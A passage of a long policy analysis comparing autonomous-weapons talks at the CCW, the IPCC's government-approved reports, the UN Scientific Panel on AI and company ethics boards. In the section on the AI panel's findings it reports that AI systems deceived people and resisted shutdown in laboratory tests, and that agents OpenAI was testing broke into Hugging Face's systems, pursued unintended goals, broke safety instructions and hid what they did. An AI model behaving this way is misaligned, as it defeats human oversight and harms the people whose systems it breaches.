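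But Russia's conduct in Geneva doesn't fit this argument well. Friday's draft would mostly have put in writing what Russia says the law already requires, yet Russia refused to negotiate it. Russia may have feared that a written text would lead to stricter interpretations later.

A court could in principle settle the legal question, and the General Assembly can decide by majority vote to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. It asked about nuclear weapons in 1994. Two years later the judges split evenly on the central question and could not say whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Impartial judges may do no better with a general question about autonomous weapons.

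The United States prefers voluntary norms. It proposed a code of conduct in 2021, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI that more than 50 countries endorsed. Governments can agree on such norms quickly and revise them as the technology changes, whereas amending a treaty takes years. American officials have also argued since 2018 that autonomy can protect civilians, because a missile that recognises its target may kill fewer bystanders than an unguided shell. A badly worded ban would also prohibit uses that protect civilians.

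The difficulty of verifying a ban also supports the American position. A drone that waits for permission to fire may differ from one that doesn't only in its software, and no inspector could tell which was which from the outside, so a country that obeyed a ban could not be sure that its rivals did.

Voluntary norms are weak because each government judges its own weapons, and a defence ministry can drop a rule as easily as it adopted it. The Guardian reported that the United States largely wants to leave controls to individual states and that the Pentagon has its own working group on autonomous weapons. Neither does much to reassure a country that might be attacked with these weapons.

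Supporters of a treaty, including the ICRC, point out that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The user needs this information to judge whether an attack is proportionate. A commander who launches a drone over a village cannot weigh the harm to people who have yet to walk into view. Existing law relies on a person to make this judgment but does not specify how much control that person must keep. The ICRC has therefore recommended banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricting the rest, for example by limiting the area and length of time in which they can operate.

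This is a stronger argument than the general claim that machines should not kill, because it identifies a specific gap. It is weaker for some weapons, such as the systems ships already carry to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Few people object to these, since the targets are obvious and civilians are rarely nearby. A treaty would need to separate such cases from others, and the draft elements may not do so well enough. The ICRC (2026) thought the experts' August draft was sufficient to begin negotiating, but said a binding treaty would need several critical additions. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate.

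Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. In 2025 Switzerland had supported starting treaty negotiations once the experts finished their work, and called the CCW the most suitable forum. It believed the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible, so the realistic choice was between a weak mandate and none. The experts now have a draft and two years to improve it, and every major military power is still taking part. The text also doesn't exclude a binding protocol.

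Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, likewise praised a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass could look half empty. The step was small. Since 2023 the group's task had been to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to elaborate an instrument, whose type is still unspecified. The defence of this outcome depends largely on whether Russia and the United States will accept in 2028 what they rejected in 2026, and neither has given much sign that it will.

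### How quickly consensus fails as members are added

A simple calculation shows how demanding the rule is. Suppose each of 128 states has the same probability *q* of objecting to a text, and each decides independently of the others. The text passes only if nobody objects:

*probability of passing = (1 − q)¹²⁸*

If *q* is 1%, the chance of passing is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. If *q* is 3%, it is about 2%. For an even chance of passing, each state must have about a 99.5% chance of accepting. The table compares this with a rule that gives only five states a veto, as in the UN Security Council, but leaves out the other votes a text would need there.

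| Chance that each state objects | Passes if all 128 must accept | Passes if only five can veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 53% | 98% |
| 1% | 28% | 95% |
| 3% | 2% | 86% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 77% |

Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all 128 states, a text could pass with up to 42 objections. With *q* at 3%, the expected number of objections is about four, so the text would almost certainly pass.

States do not decide independently. Allies often object together, which makes agreement more likely than the formula implies. If all the objections came from one bloc that acted together 3% of the time, the text would pass 97% of the time. One state's objection also makes it less necessary for others to object, and the United States had less need to block the text while Russia was doing so. The probability of objecting also varies by state. Most of the 128 have no plans to build these weapons and would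 almost never object, while Russia was nearly certain to. If a single member is sure to refuse, the chance of passing is zero, even if the other 127 strongly support the text.

Delegates also rewrite a text until nobody objects, which is why CCW meetings usually adopt something. The formula ignores this, so it is a poor forecast of how often the talks will end with no document, but it explains the pressure on the document's content. With so many possible objectors, the drafters must remove anything that even one of them strongly dislikes. The final text in Geneva had the consent of all 128 members, but it was much further from what most of them wanted than the text they began with.

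Consensus can also protect the majority from a bad deal. In 2011 the United States and other large military powers proposed a CCW protocol that would have restricted but not banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. About 50 states refused, mainly because they had already agreed on a full ban elsewhere and thought the new protocol would make continued use look legitimate.

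### The way out used for landmines and cluster munitions

That ban is one of two treaties that frustrated members negotiated outside the CCW. The first came after the CCW restricted antipersonnel landmines in 1996 but did not ban them. Canada then invited any willing government to return within about a year and sign a complete ban. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left without getting them. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in 1999.

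Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in 2007, after the CCW's member countries had again failed to agree on negotiations. Governments adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, and it took effect in 2010.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither treaty, but both treaties still accomplished a good deal. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and by the end of 2023 members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left by war fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but have risen since, largely because of new wars. Some countries outside the landmine treaty also changed their behaviour, and the United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991. It is uncertain how much of this change is due to the treaty,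 since armies were also losing interest in a crude weapon that endangered their own troops.

War in Europe has shown the limits of this approach. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The United States, bound by neither treaty, gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while at war, so it announced it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for.

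The landmine treaty has not collapsed, as about 160 countries remain in it. But the countries that left were those most likely to need mines, and they feared a neighbour that had never given them up. A treaty without the main military powers works best when its members do not expect to fight one of them. The CCW would not have solved this problem, because it would have produced no ban at all.

Løvold argues that governments serious about limiting AI weapons must now look outside the CCW. They could copy Canada and Norway, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Days later, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The votes on autonomous weapons since 2023 suggest that a similar majority might be available.

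Such a treaty would probably achieve less for autonomous weapons than the earlier ones did for mines. Landmines were cheap, old and of limited value to advanced armies, while the United States and Russia both want to be free to develop AI weapons. It is also harder for a government to prove that it has removed a capability from its software than that it has blown up its mines. A ban could still influence arms companies, banks and allies of the countries that stay out, and it would give members an agreed standard for their own forces. It might also be more precise than anything the CCW could adopt, since the drafters would not need Russia's consent.

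## Scientific panels on climate change and on AI

Scientific panels require much less of governments than weapons treaties do, but governments have still fought over single words in the reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. One objection can hold up a decision there, as in the talks on autonomous weapons. The UN's newer panel on AI publishes without government approval, so comparing the two can show what a panel gains and loses when the governments it advises also approve its advice.

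### How the IPCC divides the work

The IPCC dates from 1988, has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. In each cycle of six or seven years, its authors review published research and write three long reports on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to cut emissions, followed by a shorter synthesis.

Governments agree on an outline for each IPCC report and nominate scientists, and an elected bureau picks the authors. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must respond to every comment. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors and received about 78,000 comments.

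The authors then draft a Summary for Policymakers, the only part that most officials read. Government delegates go through it line by line, often for a week or more, with authors in the room. A sentence stays in only if no government keeps objecting to it. Authors can refuse wording that conflicts with the full report, so governments can soften or delete a finding but cannot reverse it. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing its text.

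### One adjective in 1995

The best-known change of wording came in Madrid in November 1995, when delegates met to approve the physical science summary of the IPCC's second assessment. New studies had found that the pattern of recent warming looked more like the effect of human pollution than natural variation. According to people who were there, the proposed sentence referred to an "appreciable" human influence on climate, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, objected. Delegates went through more than two dozen adjectives before Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, suggested "discernible". The published sentence was "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

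Changing "appreciable" to "discernible" weakened the claim, because a discernible influence may be large enough to detect but too small to matter. The procedure also unintentionally exposed the scientists to accusations of misconduct. After the Madrid meeting, the lead author of the underlying chapter revised it, partly to match the summary. The IPCC's rules allowed this, but in June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, writing in *The Wall Street Journal*, accused the scientists of corrupting the review process, and opponents of climate policy repeated the charge for years.

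In return, the IPCC got the oil exporters' consent to a statement that people were changing the climate, though this did not commit them to any policy. When most ministers endorsed the assessment in Geneva in July 1996, Saudi Arabia, Russia and others objected to the ministers' declaration. But a government that had approved the summary could no longer easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few scientists.

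The concession looks worthwhile in hindsight, since the evidence in 1995 was still fairly new and the weaker word was easier to defend. Strong statements can also pass line-by-line approval, as in 2021, when governments approved a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

Deletions are harder to defend. In April 2014 governments removed several figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions, because some delegations feared the grouping would influence the coming negotiations over how much each country should cut. The figures stayed in the full report, where few officials would see them.

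### The 2010 review and conflicts of interest

Government approval is a poor check on accuracy. The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts included a badly wrong claim, taken from a campaign group's report, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was in a chapter, not in the summary that delegates had examined line by line.

After the mistake became a scandal, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall but that the IPCC's management had not kept up with the growing workload and public scrutiny. The committee called for an executive committee, stronger checks on how authors handle reviewers' comments, and more consistent language about uncertainty. It did not propose to end government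 approval of the summaries, and suggested only that governments send written comments beforehand to save time.

The reviewers also found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy more than twenty years after its founding. Governments adopted one in 2011. It requires authors and officers to disclose financial and other interests that could affect their work. It does not treat a strong opinion as a conflict if the person has nothing to gain from it, and relies on balanced author teams to deal with bias. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a standing committee reviews the forms but keeps them confidential, and contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a public database.

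### Three years without a timetable

Governments can't agree on when the IPCC should publish the reports of its seventh assessment cycle, which began in July 2023. In the six earlier cycles, they settled the timetable within two years, and in the first they took seven months, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. This time they have failed to agree at six meetings in a row, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa.

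The dispute concerns the "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The second stocktake will gather evidence, assess it between June 2027 and June 2028, and end in political negotiations in November 2028. Dozens of countries want all three IPCC reports out by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want more time. In Addis Ababa governments narrowed the choices to four, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*:

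| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | All out before the stocktake ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Yes |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | No |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | No |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Yes |

Under all four options, only the physical science report would be ready before the technical assessment ends. The dispute is therefore over whether negotiators will have the other two reports in the last months, when governments decide on their conclusions.

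Supporters of a slower timetable say poorer countries have fewer experts to review drafts, and their researchers need more time to publish work before the cut-off date. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's representative to the IPCC, said the faster schedule left developing countries too little time for both. Saudi Arabia argued that the IPCC does more than supply the stocktake and should not compress its work to fit an outside deadline.

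Others doubt these reasons. Luxembourg pointed out that the faster schedule is no more rushed than the one for the fifth assessment, and that the pandemic had delayed the sixth. In Lima the IPCC's co-chairs offered a compromise with longer review periods, but it also failed. According to Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics, many of the poorest countries and small island states support the faster timetable, even though the slower one is supposed to help them. Kari de Pryck, who lectures in environmental science at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments on inclusion were legitimate. Both are probably true, and under the consensus rule an objection can block a decision whether it is sincere or tactical.

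Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, complained that delegates in Lima had spent their time on "pronouns and footnotes" while a hurricane swept through the Caribbean, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. Without an agreed timetable for the seventh assessment report (AR7), its authors have kept writing on the basis of yearly decisions. Skea warned that this could not continue past 2026, because the competing timetables diverge during 2027 and the budget depends on which one governments choose. In early December, governments agreed on funding that lets the work continue into 2027 but again put off deciding on the timetable, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported.

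### The American withdrawal

The United States, long one of the IPCC's largest donors, has taken no part in these compromises. It pulled out of the Hangzhou meeting days before the start (Mohite 2025, *Between urgency and inclusion*). On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. Carbon Brief has since fact-checked what it calls Trump's false claims about the IPCC and a widely used high-emissions scenario.

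American scientists can still write and review reports as individuals. Apart from money, the larger loss is the US government's consent. If American delegates stay away when other governments approve the next summaries, they will be unable to weaken them, but the US government will not have endorsed them either. Leaving would undo the 1995 bargain for the country with the largest historical emissions. Rejoining would not be hard, since the IPCC is open to all UN members.

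### How governments designed the AI panel

The UN General Assembly adopted the rules for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The rules, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provide for 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The panel covers only non-military AI. It must produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

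Governments can comment when the panel's co-chairs brief the General Assembly, which happens up to twice a year, but neither governments nor UN staff approve the text.

This independence was contentious. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Developing countries were reasonably concerned that, because most of them do not build advanced AI, the assessment could be written around other countries' priorities. They won a commitment to geographical balance and "due consideration" for governments' nominees, but no governing role.

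There was wide agreement on keeping out technology companies and the rest of the UN system, whose agencies compete for AI work and funding. Governments did not want the UN's digital technology office alone to serve as secretariat, according to Oweke, so the resolution calls on staff from across the UN. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* says that, in practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with members from two other UN agencies, and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

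Governments could not agree on detailed procedures for the AI panel, so they left it to write its own. The IPCC's member governments, by contrast, set its rules, including those on conflicts of interest and the handling of drafts. Without rules imposed by governments, the AI panel's 40 members can move quickly, but they also decide how to settle their own disagreements and whether to disclose how they did so.

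The resolution gives governments a separate place for political arguments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It meets yearly for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its report there, and governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. Its co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. In 2027 they are also to seek common understandings, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital cooperation.

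The General Assembly may use that review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. Members can write what they like, but governments could change or end the panel's mandate less than two years after appointing them. The panel also has no dedicated budget. The resolution directs the secretariat to work within existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions.

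### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, and the Secretary-General recommended a list of 40. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

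The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so her objection is wrong about the panel itself. It applies better to what might follow, since shared findings make it easier for governments to agree on rules. Yet the United States had not blocked consensus on the resolution six months earlier, and two of the panel's 40 members are American professors.

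Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing a potential conflict of interest from the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists one Russian, Andrei Neznamov, who manages work on "human-centric AI" at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Working for a state bank does not prove that someone takes instructions from the state, but outsiders can hardly check whether a member serves in a "personal capacity," especially if the member comes from a country where defying the government is dangerous.

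### What the panel has found

The members first met in March 2026 and chose as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They split into seven working groups and met several times a week. On 1 July they released a preliminary report, which Ressa said they had written in about a month and a half. Its main findings, as the co-chairs presented them at a United Nations briefing unless another source is named, are these:

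- AI's abilities are growing fast. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
- Safeguards are not keeping up with those abilities, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page calls the central warning.
- No known technique guarantees that AI systems will follow instructions or laws, and in laboratory tests some have deceived people and resisted being shut down.
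- Power is concentrated, with 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China.
- Countries that depend on foreign models and data centres may lose practical control over standards and safeguards, according to a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*.
- AI is already useful in health, agriculture and science, but the benefits are spreading unevenly.
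- The evidence is too thin for confident conclusions about jobs, economic growth or the environment.
- More than 40 instruments for governing AI exist, but they are fragmented, and developers set their own limits for releasing risky models without outside checks.

The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to act well, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may act too late.

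On 21 September the panel published its first brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises it. The panel found that three conditions for losing control were present at once outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Basic security practices had been overlooked, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. It concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control more capable agents, and that a local failure could spread across borders.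 It did not predict a severe loss of control.

The brief is the best evidence so far in favor of the panel's design. It appeared within months of the incident and examined a leading American company's conduct in detail. If governments had to approve the panel's texts line by line, the United States could have delayed or softened the brief.

Scientists on a panel without governments still face pressure to compromise. Ressa told diplomats in June that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She found scientists from rival countries surprisingly ready to agree. That suggests much of the trouble at the IPCC comes from national interests rather than scientific doubt, although the AI panel has not yet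 worked on anything like dividing up emission cuts.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke questions whether the panel can resist the industry's influence, and notes that people have accused some of these firms of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. One argument for including such members is that companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not. Four members could not win a vote on their own, but if the panel decides by consensus, one determined member might be able to weaken its conclusions.

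The panel's main protection is disclosure. Members must report financial, professional and personal interests to the UN when nominated and throughout their terms. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the panel had published none of these declarations. It had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of a technology fortune) without giving amounts or conditions. That only partly meets the resolution's request that voluntary contributions be public "in the interest of full transparency". The critics stress that they have no evidence of capture. They also disclose their own connections, including that one of them sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

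They also criticise the panel's methods. The report warns that developers test their own products, yet many of its claims about AI's abilities rest on developers' data. It says that "no member endorses every point" but does not show where members disagreed. It also gives more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, which matches the interests of some prominent members. A published account of how the panel chose its topics would show whether this emphasis reflects the evidence. In February, Britain had urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

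Funding became a bigger issue four days after the September brief, when the British newspaper *Byline Times* published an investigation titled *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. As the title indicates, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" in response. A tie to a donor is weaker evidence of bias than a salary from a company, and the September brief did not favour OpenAI. But a donor who has invested in one AI company may also gain from criticism of its rivals, or from the impression that AI is extremely powerful. Readers can't weigh that possibility without knowing who received what, so the UN's acknowledgement strengthens the case for publishing the declarations in full.

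Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a more philosophical criticism, comparing the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or where a system's goals come from. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this wording will neglect the companies responsible. The omission is real but probably has little effect, because the same report attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", as Salvaggio acknowledges, and lawmakers can decide who is liable however a scientific report defines AI.

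### Assent against speed

The IPCC accepts delay to obtain governments' assent, which the AI panel forgoes in order to work faster. Bengio defended the AI panel's choice in July by distinguishing truth from preferences. When the two mix, he said, "the truth gets distorted", and he cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen that process advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart.

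AI also changes much faster than the climate. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere increases by roughly 0.6% a year, or about 4% over the IPCC's seven-year cycle, so an old climate report is still a decent guide. Bengio said that AI's abilities, by some measures, double every few months. A measure that doubles every six months grows about 16,000-fold in seven years. Such a trend may not last that long, but a panel on the IPCC's schedule would still be describing systems that nobody used any more.

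Approval accounts for less of the IPCC's slowness than this contrast implies. The IPCC finished its first assessment in August 1990, 21 months after its first meeting, even though governments approved those summaries too. In a normal cycle the approval meetings take only a few weeks. Most of the time goes into writing and into rounds of outside review that produce tens of thousands of comments. The AI panel saved time mainly by doing much less of this. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel might later set up a way to consult experts who are not members. Government control does add the power to delay, as the dispute over the timetable shows.

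A panel could therefore open its work to more checking without giving anyone a veto. Under a proposal from the negotiations, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), working groups would have published preliminary drafts as soon as the groups approved them. Governments and companies could then have objected in public, and the working groups could have answered without needing anyone's consent.

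Such a process would still lack the line-by-line government approval that the IPCC obtained in Madrid. A government that dislikes the AI panel's findings can dismiss them as the views of 40 people it did not choose, and the United States has already voted against appointing the panel's members. The ozone treaty's expert panels also report without line-by-line approval, but they report to governments that agreed in advance to reconsider the treaty's limits in light of new science, and governments have made no such agreement about AI.

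### How to tell which design has more influence

The IPCC has had 38 years to influence governments and the AI panel less than one, so it is too early to compare their results directly. It would be fairer to compare them at the same age. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992, 21 months after the IPCC's first assessment. The AI panel will reach the equivalent point in about April 2028, if the General Assembly lets it continue that long.

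Citations would be weak evidence, because governments like to quote science that supports what they already want. A government accepting a finding that was inconvenient for it would be stronger evidence. An early test will come at the Dialogue in May 2027, when the panel presents its first full annual report. If American and Chinese delegates argue about what to do without disputing the facts, the panel will have achieved without formal approval much of what the IPCC gains from having it. If they dispute the facts or ignore the report, formal approval will look more valuable.

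Researchers could also look for decisions that governments would not otherwise have made. After the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target. They recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and the government made that law in June 2019. The link between the report and the law is fairly clear, though public protests also put pressure on the government. A comparable case for AI would be a regulator citing the September brief when it requires companies to contain agents during tests. Guterres called for a common framework in November, two months after the brief, but this is poor evidence of the brief's influence because he had been urging governments to control AI for years.

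The IPCC's delay may also test how much government approval of its reports matters. If the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions miss the 2028 stocktake, negotiators will have to rely on other sources, such as the International Energy Agency and the UN's annual reports on emissions, whose text governments do not approve line by line. Hare expects this to weaken the Paris Agreement, because it would let in less reliable science. If the stocktake still reaches conclusions about as strong as those of 2023, when the IPCC's reports were available, government approval will have turned out to matter less than its defenders think. The comparison will be rough, because other things will have changed by then, including the American position.

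For now, the best evidence that the IPCC has influence is how hard governments try to control it. According to Carbon Brief, its fifth assessment has a reputation for informing the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement. At successive meetings, some governments have resisted a timetable that would put the next reports in front of negotiators. They would have little reason to do so if they expected nobody to act on the reports. The AI panel has met no comparable resistance since the February vote, perhaps because its design leaves governments few ways to resist, or because they do not yet expect its reports to harm their interests.

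## Ethics boards and oversight boards set up by technology companies

The UN's AI panel was free to criticise OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, but it has no power over the company. Some technology companies have set up bodies to judge their own conduct. The weakest could only give advice, while the strongest can halt a product or choose most of a firm's directors. Because the company usually wrote the first version of the body's mandate, it matters a lot who appoints the members, who funds the body, what the members may see and decide, and who can abolish it.

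### Boards that could only advise

A company can close its advisory board at any time. Google and Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, also chose their boards' members, paid the boards' costs and decided what information the members saw.

Google announced its external council on AI on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April. According to Adams, in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*, the eight members were to meet four times that year and make recommendations. Within a week one person had declined a seat and Google's staff had petitioned against another, Time reported. The petition was against Kay Coles James, who led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because staff objected to her views on transgender people and immigration. Google added a note to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible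 development of AI* (Walker, 2019), saying the council couldn't function as it had wanted "in the current environment". The council had no powers and little to offer except its members' standing, so a dispute over membership was enough to end it.

Google had made a bigger promise in private in 2014, when it bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind and agreed to create an ethics and safety board. According to the Oxford Martin School, DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn believed that other offers were better financially and that DeepMind chose Google partly because of this promise. 9to5Google, relaying a magazine report, described a contract that gave the board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) that DeepMind might create.

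That would have been an enormous power, but it depended on an invention that did not yet exist. Outsiders never learned who sat on the board. A separate panel for DeepMind's health projects worked in public from June 2016, and its members included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. It ended after Google took over DeepMind's health team in 2018.

DeepMind's managers spent years seeking an independent legal structure (Slashdot, *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*). They suggested spinning off part of the lab or adopting a legal form that nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). DeepMind had the most leverage before its sale to Google, when it could still choose another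 buyer, but by 2021 Google owned the lab and paid for its computers.

Axon listened to its AI ethics board at first, and in 2019 it took the board's advice not to put face recognition on its body cameras. AI News reported that in the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. After a gunman then killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by announcing a much larger plan. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) describes armed drones stationed in likely targets for shootings, surrounded by cameras streaming live video.

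Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June 2022, and Axon halted the project (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

The board got its way on the drones, but only by breaking up, and its influence did not last. Axon set up a new advisory council, and The Markup reported in September 2023 that the company had bought a maker of military drones. In December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces, which undid the board's best-known success.

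### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board the final say on individual posts. The Board began taking cases in October 2020 and has about 20 members, including lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped it pick the other founding members. The Board now selects its own new members, and the trustees who manage its money formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for a ruling.

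A user or Meta can bring a case, and the Board decides whether the post stays up. Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject.

The Board used both powers in a June 2023 case about a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to take the video down and advised it to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

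Meta has upheld the Oversight Board's rulings on cases, according to the Board's own five-year review, summarised in Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*. Meta's response to the Board's policy advice is harder to measure. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 300 recommendations since January 2021 and finds "implementation or progress" on 74% of them, using a method that requires proof from Meta. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives a similar figure, about 75%, but describes it as the share implemented.

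By December 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Of the 73 policy and enforcement recommendations that Meta was still tracking in the second half of that year, 13 were complete and 47 were in progress, according to an appendix from Meta. The overall completion rate is presumably higher, because the appendix omits recommendations that Meta finished earlier. These counts also give small clarifications the same weight as major changes, such as Meta's 2024 decision to label AI-generated content, which the Board had recommended.

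The Oversight Board relies on Meta for much of its information. In 2021, leaked documents showed that Meta ran a separate review system for posts by millions of prominent users. The Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about it.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, without telling the public whether it had studied the effects on human rights. The Board could still overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, but it could not restore the old rules, because Meta had kept control of the decisions that affected the most people.

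Meta also controls how long the Board lasts. It funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it can let the money run out. In May 2026 it added $13 million, enough to keep the Board going through 2028, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Meta had already cut the Board's funding earlier that year and was reportedly planning more cuts, according to techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028*, which relays a report by the newsletter Platformer. Meta may stop paying altogether after 2028.

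### OpenAI's board in November 2023

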